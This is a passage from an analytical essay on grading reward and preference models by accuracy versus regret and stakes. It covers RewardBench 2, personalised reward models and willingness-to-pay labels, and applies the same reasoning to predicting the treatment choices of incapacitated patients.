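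This is the best result for accuracy in the study, but similarity between models from the same family explains part of it. Five of the 13 reward models in this version were also from the Skywork family, and they gave the five largest gains. Without them, the correlation for ordinary accuracy is about 0.5, which is still better than anything in the main experiment but is weak evidence with only eight models left. I would therefore read the main experiment as showing only that accuracy can be useless under one reasonable definition of quality, since it can be quite informative under another.

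The definition matters for benchmarks too. Malik and colleagues created *RewardBench 2* (2025) as the successor to RewardBench. It has a public leaderboard, and they tried to show that its scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Of the 13 reward models in the main experiment, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score (84.1) was among the four worst for every language model. The one with the lowest score (30.6) gave the second- or third-largest gain for three of the language models.

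This comparison is unfair to the benchmark, because RewardBench 2's labels and ArmoRM's scores may favour different responses. Shang and colleagues removed that difference by relabelling the RewardBench 2 pairs with ArmoRM. Choosing the most accurate reward model on those pairs still led to regrets of 28%, 24%, 25% and 6%, each higher than when the pairs came from the training prompts. The remaining difference is in the prompts and responses, which is the problem of coverage. Developers would probably choose better by testing reward models on a few hundred of the prompts they plan to train on than by relying on a leaderboard.

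### Reward models for individual users

Some reward models are meant to predict what a particular user prefers. Training a separate language model for every user would take a great deal of computation, so *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies reward-guided decoding, which takes less. The language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program takes the most likely tokens, adds the reward model's score for each to the language model's own score, and picks the token with the highest total.

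A reward model that ranks finished responses well may be a poor guide halfway through a sentence. The language model's own preferences may also outweigh it. Rezk and colleagues therefore measure

policy accuracy = share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher combined score.

One study compared several personalised reward models with general ones on three datasets. On the first, which has people's preferences between summaries, the language models alone had a policy accuracy of 62% to 65%. One personalised method, LoRE, did well on both measures, with 82.6% accuracy for the reward model and about 81% policy accuracy. Another had 76.8% accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, so adding its scores made the combined ranking worse than the language model's own. A general reward model with an accuracy of 38.7% had a higher policy accuracy than this second method, at 62.5%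 with the largest language model, presumably because its scores changed the language model's ranking less.

Across all the methods, the Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) between accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31. On the second dataset, which covers a wide range of people and views, it was 0.17 to 0.29. The most accurate reward model there was a general one, at 77.9%, but the method with the highest policy accuracy had a reward model that was 9.5 points less accurate. With larger language models, the correlation was somewhat stronger on this dataset and weaker on the first.

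Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that someone else wrote. For the third dataset, Rezk and colleagues asked language models to write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored them on, among other things, word overlap with the researchers' own titles. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, the best reward-based methods all scored 45.9 to 46.0 on word overlap, although their reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy. The correlations of accuracy and policy accuracy with word overlap were all slightly negative.

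Rezk and colleagues treat this as a crisis for choosing reward models, but I think that is too strong. If the best methods produce equally good titles, a developer who chooses among them by accuracy loses almost nothing. The larger loss came from using reward-guided decoding. Showing the language model similar examples of the user's earlier work scored 48.9, about three points higher than any reward-based method. Comparing reward models by accuracy couldn't reveal this, because the comparison leaves out the option of using no reward model. Word overlap is also a narrow measure of a title, since two good titles for the same paper may share few words.

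The same experiment shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate its own results. One reward model preferred the titles written under its guidance to those the language model wrote alone at least 99.8% of the time, but the guided titles had slightly less word overlap with the real titles.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for accuracy. Its benchmark has 2,830 questions from users, each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human raters gave the two kinds of answer fairly similar marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. No reward model got more than 75.94% of the pairs right in any of the three subject areas.

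To test whether these scores predict results, Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model. They also trained the small model on each reward model's scores. A larger language model then judged the responses against each user's list. Its judgements agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, so it was a more reliable judge than most.

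| Rank correlation with results | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Earlier benchmark, first dataset | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Earlier benchmark, second dataset | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use. The new benchmark did predict performance better than the earlier one, and its advantage was larger on a measure that emphasises the top of the ranking, where it scored about 0.92 against 0.66 to 0.70. But six reward models are too few to support the conclusion. If six models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 about one time in four. The rankings that scored 0.66 to 0.70 also had almost no correlation with the results, so 0.92 should be compared with a high baseline.

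They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes the estimate of each reward model's accuracy precise, but it doesn't add reward models to the comparison.

One clear advantage of the benchmark is that its pairs and its final judge use the same lists of what users wanted. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to validate benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for judging results by generic standards or on unrelated tasks. An accuracy test has a much better chance of predicting results when both define quality in the same way.

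### Choices that people made

All of these studies except the one with researchers' titles use a model to judge quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recorded human choices, such as which answer to a maths question the asker accepted or which papers a conference selected.

The comparison is between two kinds of preference model. The articulated model uses only a text's scores on a list of criteria. A program checks some of these criteria, and a language model judges the others from written descriptions. For a maths answer, one criterion is that every inference is justified. The full model also learns from the text itself, so it can pick up qualities that nobody has put into words. The comparison matters to developers because many now train language models on written criteria.

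Each model picks its favourite from a group of texts, such as all the answers to one question. A pick counts as 1 if people chose that text and 0 if they didn't. The selection regret is then

selection regret = hit rate of the full model − hit rate of the articulated model.

With utilities of 0 and 1, this is how much more regret the articulated model has than the full one. It doesn't say how far either model is from a perfect picker. The regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, a result that would occur by chance about once in a hundred times if the two models were equally good. Five of the tasks were:

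| What people chose | Extra hits per 100 groups | Odds in favour of the full model when the picks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Papers they cited often | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Papers to accept | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Maths answers to accept | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers to highlight | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Stories to upvote | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Spangher and colleagues provide good evidence that accuracy can matter for decisions. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, and they weakened the articulated model by removing some of its criteria. The larger the resulting gap in accuracy between the two models, the larger the selection regret tended to be, with a correlation of 0.65. It didn't matter much whether they removed the best criteria, the worst or a random selection.

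Accuracy was a poorer guide for comparisons across tasks. The two models differed less in accuracy when predicting which maths answer the asker would accept than when predicting votes on answers, but the selection regret was about 0.07 for acceptance and only 0.01 for votes. Spangher and colleagues explain that a small loss of accuracy does more damage when the candidates in a group have similar scores. A developer can therefore use accuracy to choose between two models for the same task, but can't infer from an accuracy gap alone how many good choices the weaker model would miss.

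Accuracy is also a better guide to decisions in this experiment than it would be in training, because the models pick from a limited number of human-written texts that resemble those in the test. When the two models ranked texts written by language models, the full model's top choice was on average at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's top choice was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. This fits the idea that written criteria leave something out, but without human choices between these texts, it doesn't show which model's top choices people would have preferred. Spangher and colleagues leave a training experiment to future work.

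Recorded choices are also an imperfect standard of truth. People may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable. Spangher and colleagues removed many such influences, including topic, venue and year, but people can still cite or upvote something for reasons unrelated to its value to them.

### Rare and severe responses

A language model trained with a reward model that wins all of these comparisons can also still give an occasional disastrous response. Shang and colleagues average ArmoRM's scores over 5,000 responses. A sample of that size can miss the rarest dangerous responses, and those it includes may hardly affect the average. Suppose one response in 1,000 were dangerous and scored 2 points below a normal one, which is roughly how far the average score fell when Llama 1B collapsed. The average would then fall by only 0.002, whereas repeated training runs of Llama 3B with the same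 reward model typically differed by about 0.008.

This also assumes that ArmoRM would give the dangerous responses low scores. If it had the same flaw as the reward model used in training, it might score them highly, and the measured regret would be zero. The hit rates of Spangher and colleagues avoid that problem but count every miss equally, whether the missed text was a joke or a scientific paper. To look for severe harm, a developer would need to use prompts that could lead to it and have people who can recognise it check the trained language model's highest-scoring responses.

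## Whether choices reveal how much is at stake

Calculating regret requires knowing how much better one option is than another, but most preference data record only which option a person picked. If these choices don't reveal the size of a preference, judging a model by regret needs other information about the stakes.

### Two questions and one improvement

Suppose the developer of a chatbot can improve its answers about medicines or its answers about tax, but not both. Version 1 gives the better answer about medicines, and version 2 gives the better answer about tax. Two opposite views of what these improvements are worth fit the same comparisons:

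| | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better medicine answer | 5 | 1 |
| Value of the better tax answer | 1 | 5 |
| Version to choose | Version 1 | Version 2 |

People with either view would prefer version 1's answer about medicines and version 2's answer about tax, no matter how often the developer asked them. A training method that receives only these comparisons must therefore select the same version under both views, and it loses 4 under one of them. Picking a version at random would lose 2 on average under either view.

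Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a case of this kind to prove that no method based only on comparisons can always find the best available model. They assume that someone, most naturally the developer, has preferences over whole models that satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the developer can rank any two models or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if model 1 is at least as good as model 2, and model 2 at least as good as model 3, then model 1 is at least as good as model 3.
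- Continuity: for any three models ranked from best to worst, some random mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order.

These axioms imply that a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of the expected utility of its responses. Comparing two responses to a prompt shows only which one has higher utility, but the sum also depends on how much higher it is.

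The theorem holds for any amount of data, but it is a worst-case result. Every method fails for some preferences and some set of available models, but such cases may be rare. If version 1 were better on both questions, comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum therefore checked whether training involves trade-offs between prompts. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 comparisons held out of training. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

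The failure can also be large. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study a language model that has m strategies for answering questions but can't recognise which one suits each question. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the ratio of the best strategy's average utility to the learned strategy's can grow at least as fast as √m.

Strategies that often lose narrowly and occasionally win by a lot are most at risk. Suppose that checking one's work makes an answer worse by 0.05 on nine questions in ten, because the answer is longer, but better by 1 on the tenth, because the check catches a mistake. The unchecked answer wins 90% of comparisons, yet checking is better by 0.055 on average. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias when they used a language model to imitate a human annotator. Given two correct answers to the same question, the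 model usually chose the one with no rechecking of earlier steps.

### What consistency can reveal

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same comparison. If their answers vary, the variation may show how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone picks A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's, and if they pick A 88% of the time, it is 2 higher. If utility follows the same formula, enough answers will reveal every utility gap.

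This inference requires the same amount of randomness in every choice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability with a separate noise level q for each prompt:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/q)).

Multiplying the gap and the noise by the same number leaves the probability unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio of the gap to the noise from choices. A gap of 1 with a noise level of 0.2 gives a probability of 99.3%, and so does a gap of 500 with a noise level of 100. The second case could be a choice between operations that patients find hard to judge.

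The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made the same point in 1927 in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. He concluded that differences people notice equally often are equal in size only if the items are equally ambiguous. He thought this assumption was safe for lifted weights that look alike, but unlikely to hold for pieces of English composition.

When nearly everyone agrees, their choices don't show how much is at stake, even if the noise is the same everywhere. With a noise level of 1, a gap of 10 produces about one dissenting answer in 22,000, and a gap of 500 produces practically none. An analyst with a few hundred answers would see complete agreement in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error in a response with replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model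 would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

The estimates also become unstable as agreement approaches 100%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers three options where people pick A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. Two models both learn the 2% correctly and learn the 99% to within one percentage point, one as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B under the first model, but only 50.1% under the second.

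In Khorasani and colleagues' audit of HelpSteer3, the dataset of human comparisons with strength ratings, agreement levels off as preferences get stronger. They hid one annotator's answer and selected pairs where all the others agreed on which response was better. When the others' average strength was about 1.2 out of 3, the hidden annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. At average strengths of 2.0 and 2.8, the hidden annotator agreed every time. Strength ratings therefore contain information about agreement, but agreement can't be used to tell a moderate preference from a strong one. The audit also doesn't show whether a high rating means that the gap between the responses is large or only that it is easy to see.

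How much choices reveal about the stakes also depends on why answers vary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets the randomness in answers as differences between annotators, each of whom would always give the same answer. On this reading, if 90% of answers favor one response, one annotator in ten evaluates the responses differently, but the 90% doesn't measure how strongly the other nine prefer their choice.

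Choices may not reveal how much is at stake even when the formula linking utilities to choice probabilities is known. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the probability of picking A is u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)). Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a probability of 90%, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001, although the stake is a hundred times smaller. They prove that under this model the best strategy can be better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to m.

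Response times can add some of the missing information. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so speed can still vary when everyone makes the same choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times are most useful for strong preferences, where choices provide little information about strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models for a similar reason. *Time will tell* (2018) derives a test that needs weaker assumptions about noise. If at least as many people have picked A as B at every moment after the question appears, one can infer that A has the higher utility.

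However, that test recovers the direction of a preference, and response time is another measure of how easy a choice is. A reader may reject a spelling error and a fatal dose equally quickly. A patient may take weeks to decide on an operation because so much depends on it, and judging by response time would then make the stake look small.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people for the size of their preference in money. They hired five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers experienced in rating AI responses. For each pair of responses, a labeler marked the better one and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it over the other. For part of the data, labelers instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers made over 25,000 judgements on conversations from two public collections, and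 reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than comparing.

The reward model then learns scores whose gaps match the stated amounts, by minimising

loss = average of [r(better) − r(worse) − amount]².

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this procedure finds the best available model with enough data, if the amounts are accurate and utility rises in proportion to money. They also adapted DPO in the same way and ran three experiments.

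The first compares two models that differ on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge each model as a whole. Here, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, and the new version favours the one with the larger total payment. The new version favoured a model that the labeler considered at least as good as the other in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. All of the difference came from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed.

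This is direct evidence that the amounts contain information missing from comparisons. It also shows that counting wins was usually good enough for these prompts. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences. Training on its exact score differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training only on their signs. The new method did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that data on the size of preferences would be worth collecting even if one could get only a tenth as much. But real people can't supply exact differences, so the experiment shows the most one could hope for.

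The third experiment trained a language model on the labelers' own judgements and tested it on pairs that it had not seen:

| How often the model favours the preferred response | Trained on directions | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by an AI model's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
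| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The two models are almost equally accurate when every pair counts the same, but they make mistakes on different kinds of pairs. Training on amounts made the model less accurate on style and more accurate on substance. This difference resembles the one between models R and H but is much smaller.

But both models are close to guessing, and the table has no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on how tightly training keeps the model close to the original. With a weaker constraint, the payment-weighted figure was 75.6% for the model trained on amounts and 47.2% for the other. With a stronger one, the figures were 28.2% and 22.8%, both far worse than a coin toss. The model trained on amounts was ahead each time, but this experiment can't establish by how much.

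### Other ways to measure a stake

Willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has. A poor patient may be able to offer only $200 for an operation that a rich one would pay $200,000 for, and even to save their own life, nobody can offer more than they can raise. It is reasonable to assume that utility rises in proportion to money when a better chatbot answer is worth a few dollars, but the assumption fails for choices that could use up someone's savings.

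People may also exaggerate their offers when they don't really have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum rely on a finding from experimental economics that real and hypothetical offers usually don't differ much. Exaggeration does harm when people exaggerate some kinds of stake more than others, such as those that sound serious. If everyone doubled every amount, the choice of model would stay the same, because all utilities would be multiplied by the same number.

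Economists discourage exaggeration with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A person states the most they would pay, a random draw sets the price, and the person buys at that price only if it is no higher than their stated maximum. Overstating the maximum can only add purchases that cost more than they are worth, and understating it can only rule out worthwhile ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this procedure with 530 people who had talked to four language models side by side. They stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10. But the payments were hypothetical, so people lost no money by answering falsely, and the $10 limit would hide any larger difference between models.

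A standard gamble measures stakes in risk instead of money. A patient with chronic pain imagines a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes death. If the patient would accept the treatment only when p is at least 0.95, life with the pain has a utility of 0.95 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and relieving the pain is worth 0.05.

This method doesn't depend on wealth, but it does depend on how people respond to risk. Many people give extra weight to an outcome that is certain. A patient who insists on a probability of 0.99 for that reason would appear to have a stake of only 0.01, a fifth as large, even though the pain is the same. The method also works badly for small stakes, because few people can say whether they would accept a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten-million risk of death to avoid a bad sandwich.

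Severity ratings are easier to collect. An annotator might rate a mistake from 1 to 5, or call one response "much better" than another. But a rating of 5 need not mean five times the harm of a rating of 1, and the scale can't distinguish between mistakes too severe for its top rating. Annotators also differ in how generously they rate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists avoiding these differences as one advantage of asking only for comparisons.

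*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which a single score typically contained much more noise than a single comparison. If comparisons are precise enough, estimates based on them can be more accurate than estimates based on scores. This is a good reason to use comparisons when a model such as Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's correctly links how consistently people choose one option over another to the size of the difference between them. When the model gets that link wrong, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

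Asking people about their general priorities seems even less reliable. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on textual measures of it. An evaluator who needs to know how much is at stake should therefore ask about particular choices.

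If records show how long patients lived after each treatment, the difference in years can serve as the stake, without the need to ask anyone. But each patient's record shows the result of only one treatment, and doctors may have operated mainly on patients who were healthier to begin with, which would make the operation seem more valuable than it is. Outcome data also leave out whatever nobody recorded, such as dignity or fear, and someone still has to decide how many years of life are worth a year without pain.

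Because each method has a different bias, an evaluator can learn something by using two of them on the same cases, and it needn't do so for every case. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, however large m is, a number of size measurements proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the best strategy's advantage within a constant factor. The useful dataset that takes the least effort to collect may therefore combine many comparisons with a few careful measurements of size.

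### Whose scale to use

All of these methods become harder to use when a choice affects several people. Suppose Ann would pay $1 for response A over B and Ben would pay $3 for B over A. B is better when measured in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $0.50 for Ann and $6 for Ben, Ann's preference becomes 2 and Ben's becomes 0.5, so A is better.

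The correction is right if Ben offers more only because he is richer, but wrong if he has a serious illness and most of his questions matter more than Ann's. We can't tell which explanation is true from the amounts alone.

Observing more of Ann's or Ben's choices could not settle it either. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten would not change any of his choices, including those between gambles. To compare his losses with Ann's, someone has to decide what to treat as equal between them, such as a dollar, a year of healthy life, or the distance between each person's best and worst outcomes. That decision is ethical as well as technical, because it determines whose losses count for more.

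The Bradley–Terry model implicitly treats decisiveness as strength of preference when it assumes the same noise level for everyone. A patient who wavers between two operations then appears to care less about the choice than a diner who always orders the same sandwich.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much utility comparisons can lose when people differ. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise level, with

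P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)).

Suppose β is 5, and 60% of people value A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 56% of comparisons, but B has the higher average utility (0.4 against 0.3). A would also win 56% of comparisons if everyone preferred it by 0.046, so a developer who sees only the win rate can't tell which population produced it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person answers one comparison, every method faces some population in which the best option has at least

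(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility that the method achieves. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1, because the share of people who pick an option then depends almost linearly on how much they care. More decisive people thus make the problem worse.

Even this result requires the ethical assumption that everyone's utilities should be measured on the same 0–1 scale. This assumption makes the average meaningful, so someone who rejects it would also reject the conclusion that B is better.

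### Who decides what counts as high-stakes

Whitfill and Slocum take the developer's preferences as the goal, which avoids comparing people. This makes the problem well defined, but it lets the developer decide whether a medical question matters more than a tax question. The developer may also save money or win more customers by ranking one above the other.

The people affected usually know best what a mistake would mean for them, so they have the strongest claim to judge how much is at stake in their own choices. But they can't also decide how much their choices count relative to other people's, because anyone could then gain influence by calling every choice vital. Paid annotators have less reason to exaggerate, but they don't bear the consequences and may not recognise a dangerous answer. Professionals such as doctors can estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be, but not how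 much a given patient would mind it.

One reasonable approach is to let people state the trade-offs within their own lives and have a body accountable to all of them set the rules for comparing one person's loss with another's. The body should publish those rules before anyone tests a model, and it can give a range where its members can't agree on a single value for a stake.

### Equal weights are also a choice

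Scoring a preference model by plain accuracy also sets stakes, by making them all equal. Accuracy is therefore not a neutral alternative, even though stakes may seem too uncertain and too contentious to use. Whitfill and Slocum make the same criticism of training on comparisons, which gives every pair equal importance whether or not anyone decided that it should.

When every case counts equally, a ranking by accuracy also depends partly on how many cases of each kind the evaluator happened to collect. Over the thousand choices, model H is 99% accurate and M is 90% accurate. If the evaluator kept all ten operations but only 99 of the 990 sandwiches, chosen at random, M and H would each make about ten mistakes. With even fewer sandwiches, M would usually be more accurate, though nobody's preferences would have changed.

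The reply doesn't apply to a researcher who reports accuracy only to describe how well a model predicts, because that researcher isn't claiming that all choices matter equally. Stakes also aren't needed to compare two models when one's mistakes are a subset of the other's, because the first model is then at least as good under any weights. Other weights aren't better just because equal weights are a choice, and weights that reflect wealth or a developer's convenience could do more harm.

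There is also a principled case for counting every choice equally when each person contributes one choice and nobody can agree on how to compare their losses, because it treats people alike, as a vote does. But it also lets a 60% majority with a mild preference outweigh a 40% minority with a great deal to lose. Someone may accept that result as fair, but they would still have to defend it, as they would any other way of weighing people's losses.

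The amount of evidence needed to support a set of weights depends on the models being compared. Preferring M to H only requires accepting that an operation matters more than ten times as much as a sandwich, and a standard gamble is hardly necessary to establish that. But if the choice is between two treatments with similar benefits and different side effects, even careful measurement may not settle it.

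## Predicting the treatment choices of incapacitated patients

Doctors often have to treat people who can't say what they want, such as patients in a coma or with advanced dementia. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when a key medical decision was due. Someone else must then predict the patient's preference and act on it, and a wrong prediction can be fatal, so these decisions are a good case for trying the four ways of grading a preference model.

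A surrogate, either a close relative or someone the patient named in advance, usually decides for the patient. If the patient left clear instructions, the surrogate should follow them. Otherwise the usual standard is substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that acting on that decision is right. If nobody knows enough about the patient to answer the factual question, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

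### How often surrogates are right

An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, so researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is on a breathing machine, and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

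*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 surrogate–patient pairs. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make them more accurate. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

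Later results have been similar on average but vary widely. Across the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), the median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. Both extremes, 33% and 100%, came from a 2009 study of only 14 pairs. All the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia were correct, compared with only a third of those who had just heard a description.

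Accuracy varies even more between scenarios within a single study. In Zettel-Watson and colleagues' 2008 study of 249 couples, wives were right 74% of the time on average, but their accuracy ranged from 1% to 97% across scenarios. In Bravo and colleagues' 2017 study, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and 36% of the time about a stroke. An overall average therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

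*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) puts surrogates' accuracy at 54% to 68%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. But random guessing is a low standard. If 80% of patients want a treatment, someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients.

All these figures count errors equally, whether the surrogate would refuse a treatment the patient wants or accept one the patient would refuse. Some also count uncertainty as an error. In a 2008 study led by Moorman of 2,750 pairs, surrogates predicted wrongly in 12% to 22% of cases and were uncertain in another 11% to 16%, and the accuracy figures count both as failures. But if doctors treat by default when a surrogate is unsure, a patient who wants treatment will get it when the surrogate is uncertain and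 not when the surrogate wrongly refuses.

### From surrogates to predictors

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the US public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuses it otherwise. It takes no account of who the patient is. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

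The surrogates were more accurate here than their overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios also gave no numerical odds, so Shalowitz and colleagues had the rule predict refusal whenever a scenario described the patient's prospects in negative terms. Even so, the surrogates, who knew the patients personally, were no more accurate than this simple rule.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. They suggested its prediction could serve as a starting point for discussion, as a default the surrogate can overrule, or as a stronger default that stands unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. A wrong prediction would do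 more harm as a strong default than as a starting point for discussion, so the regret from using the predictor depends on its role as well as its accuracy.

Some critics objected that statistics about similar people don't reflect a patient's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* by defending a personalised predictor, which would be a large language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails, health records and interview answers. They have not yet finished and tested a prototype.

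The nearest thing so far is the program that Starke and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained it on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and its mean accuracy was up to 70.6%. According to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich, it predicted people's wishes about treatment for cardiac arrest at least as well as their relatives did.

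Critics of the personalised predictor argue that it would have to be much more accurate than surrogates to justify its costs and risks. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor that is only as accurate as surrogates could still be faster, ease the burden on distressed relatives, and help patients who have no surrogate. But how accurate a predictor needs to be also depends on which mistakes it makes.

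### A hundred patients

Suppose 100 incapacitated patients need a treatment to survive, and 80 would want it while 20 would refuse. A uniform predictor classifies all 100 as wanting the treatment. A selective predictor classifies 40 as refusing it, of whom 20 really would refuse and 20 would want it. Doctors follow the predictions.

| | Uniform predictor | Selective predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 |
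| Patients treated against their wishes | 20 | 0 |
| Patients denied a treatment they want | 0 | 20 |

Both predictors are 80% accurate, but their errors are of opposite kinds. Let t be the loss to a patient from unwanted treatment and d the loss from being denied a wanted one. The total regret is 20t for the uniform predictor and 20d for the selective one:

| Cost of each error | Uniform predictor | Selective predictor |
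|---|---|---|
| t = 1, d = 10 | 20 | 200 |
| t = 1, d = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| t = 10, d = 1 | 200 | 20 |

The uniform predictor has less regret than the selective one if denial is worse than unwanted treatment, and more if unwanted treatment is worse. A more accurate predictor can have more regret than a less accurate one. For example, a third predictor with 85% accuracy, whose 15 errors are all denials, has more regret than the uniform predictor if d is more than a third larger than t.

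Worst-case regret helps when people can't agree on the costs. Suppose t is 1 and they agree only that d lies between 0.5 and 10. Choosing the uniform predictor could lose at most 10 more than choosing the selective one, which happens if d is 0.5. The opposite choice could lose 180 more if d is 10, so a cautious hospital would pick the uniform predictor.

Weighting the accuracy score by stakes leads to the same choice of predictor when denial is the worse error. If t is 1 and d is 10, the uniform predictor has a weighted accuracy of 97.6% and the selective one 75.6%. These weights depend on what each patient wants, so they suit scoring final decisions but would distort the probabilities a predictor reports.

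Reporting probabilities would greatly improve the selective predictor. The 60 patients it predicts will accept treatment all want it, and so do half of the other 40. If it reported probabilities of 100% and 50%, its Brier score would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 for a uniform predictor that reported 80% for everyone. Doctors who thought denying wanted treatment was worse than giving unwanted treatment would treat all 100 patients, as they would with the uniform predictor. Those who thought the opposite would withhold treatment from the 40 patients given a 50% probability.

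The selective predictor with a suitable threshold never leads to more regret than the uniform one, whatever t and d are. This advantage shows up in the Brier score but not in accuracy. Doctors could also use the probabilities to identify the 40 patients whose families they should talk to before deciding.

### Which mistake is worse

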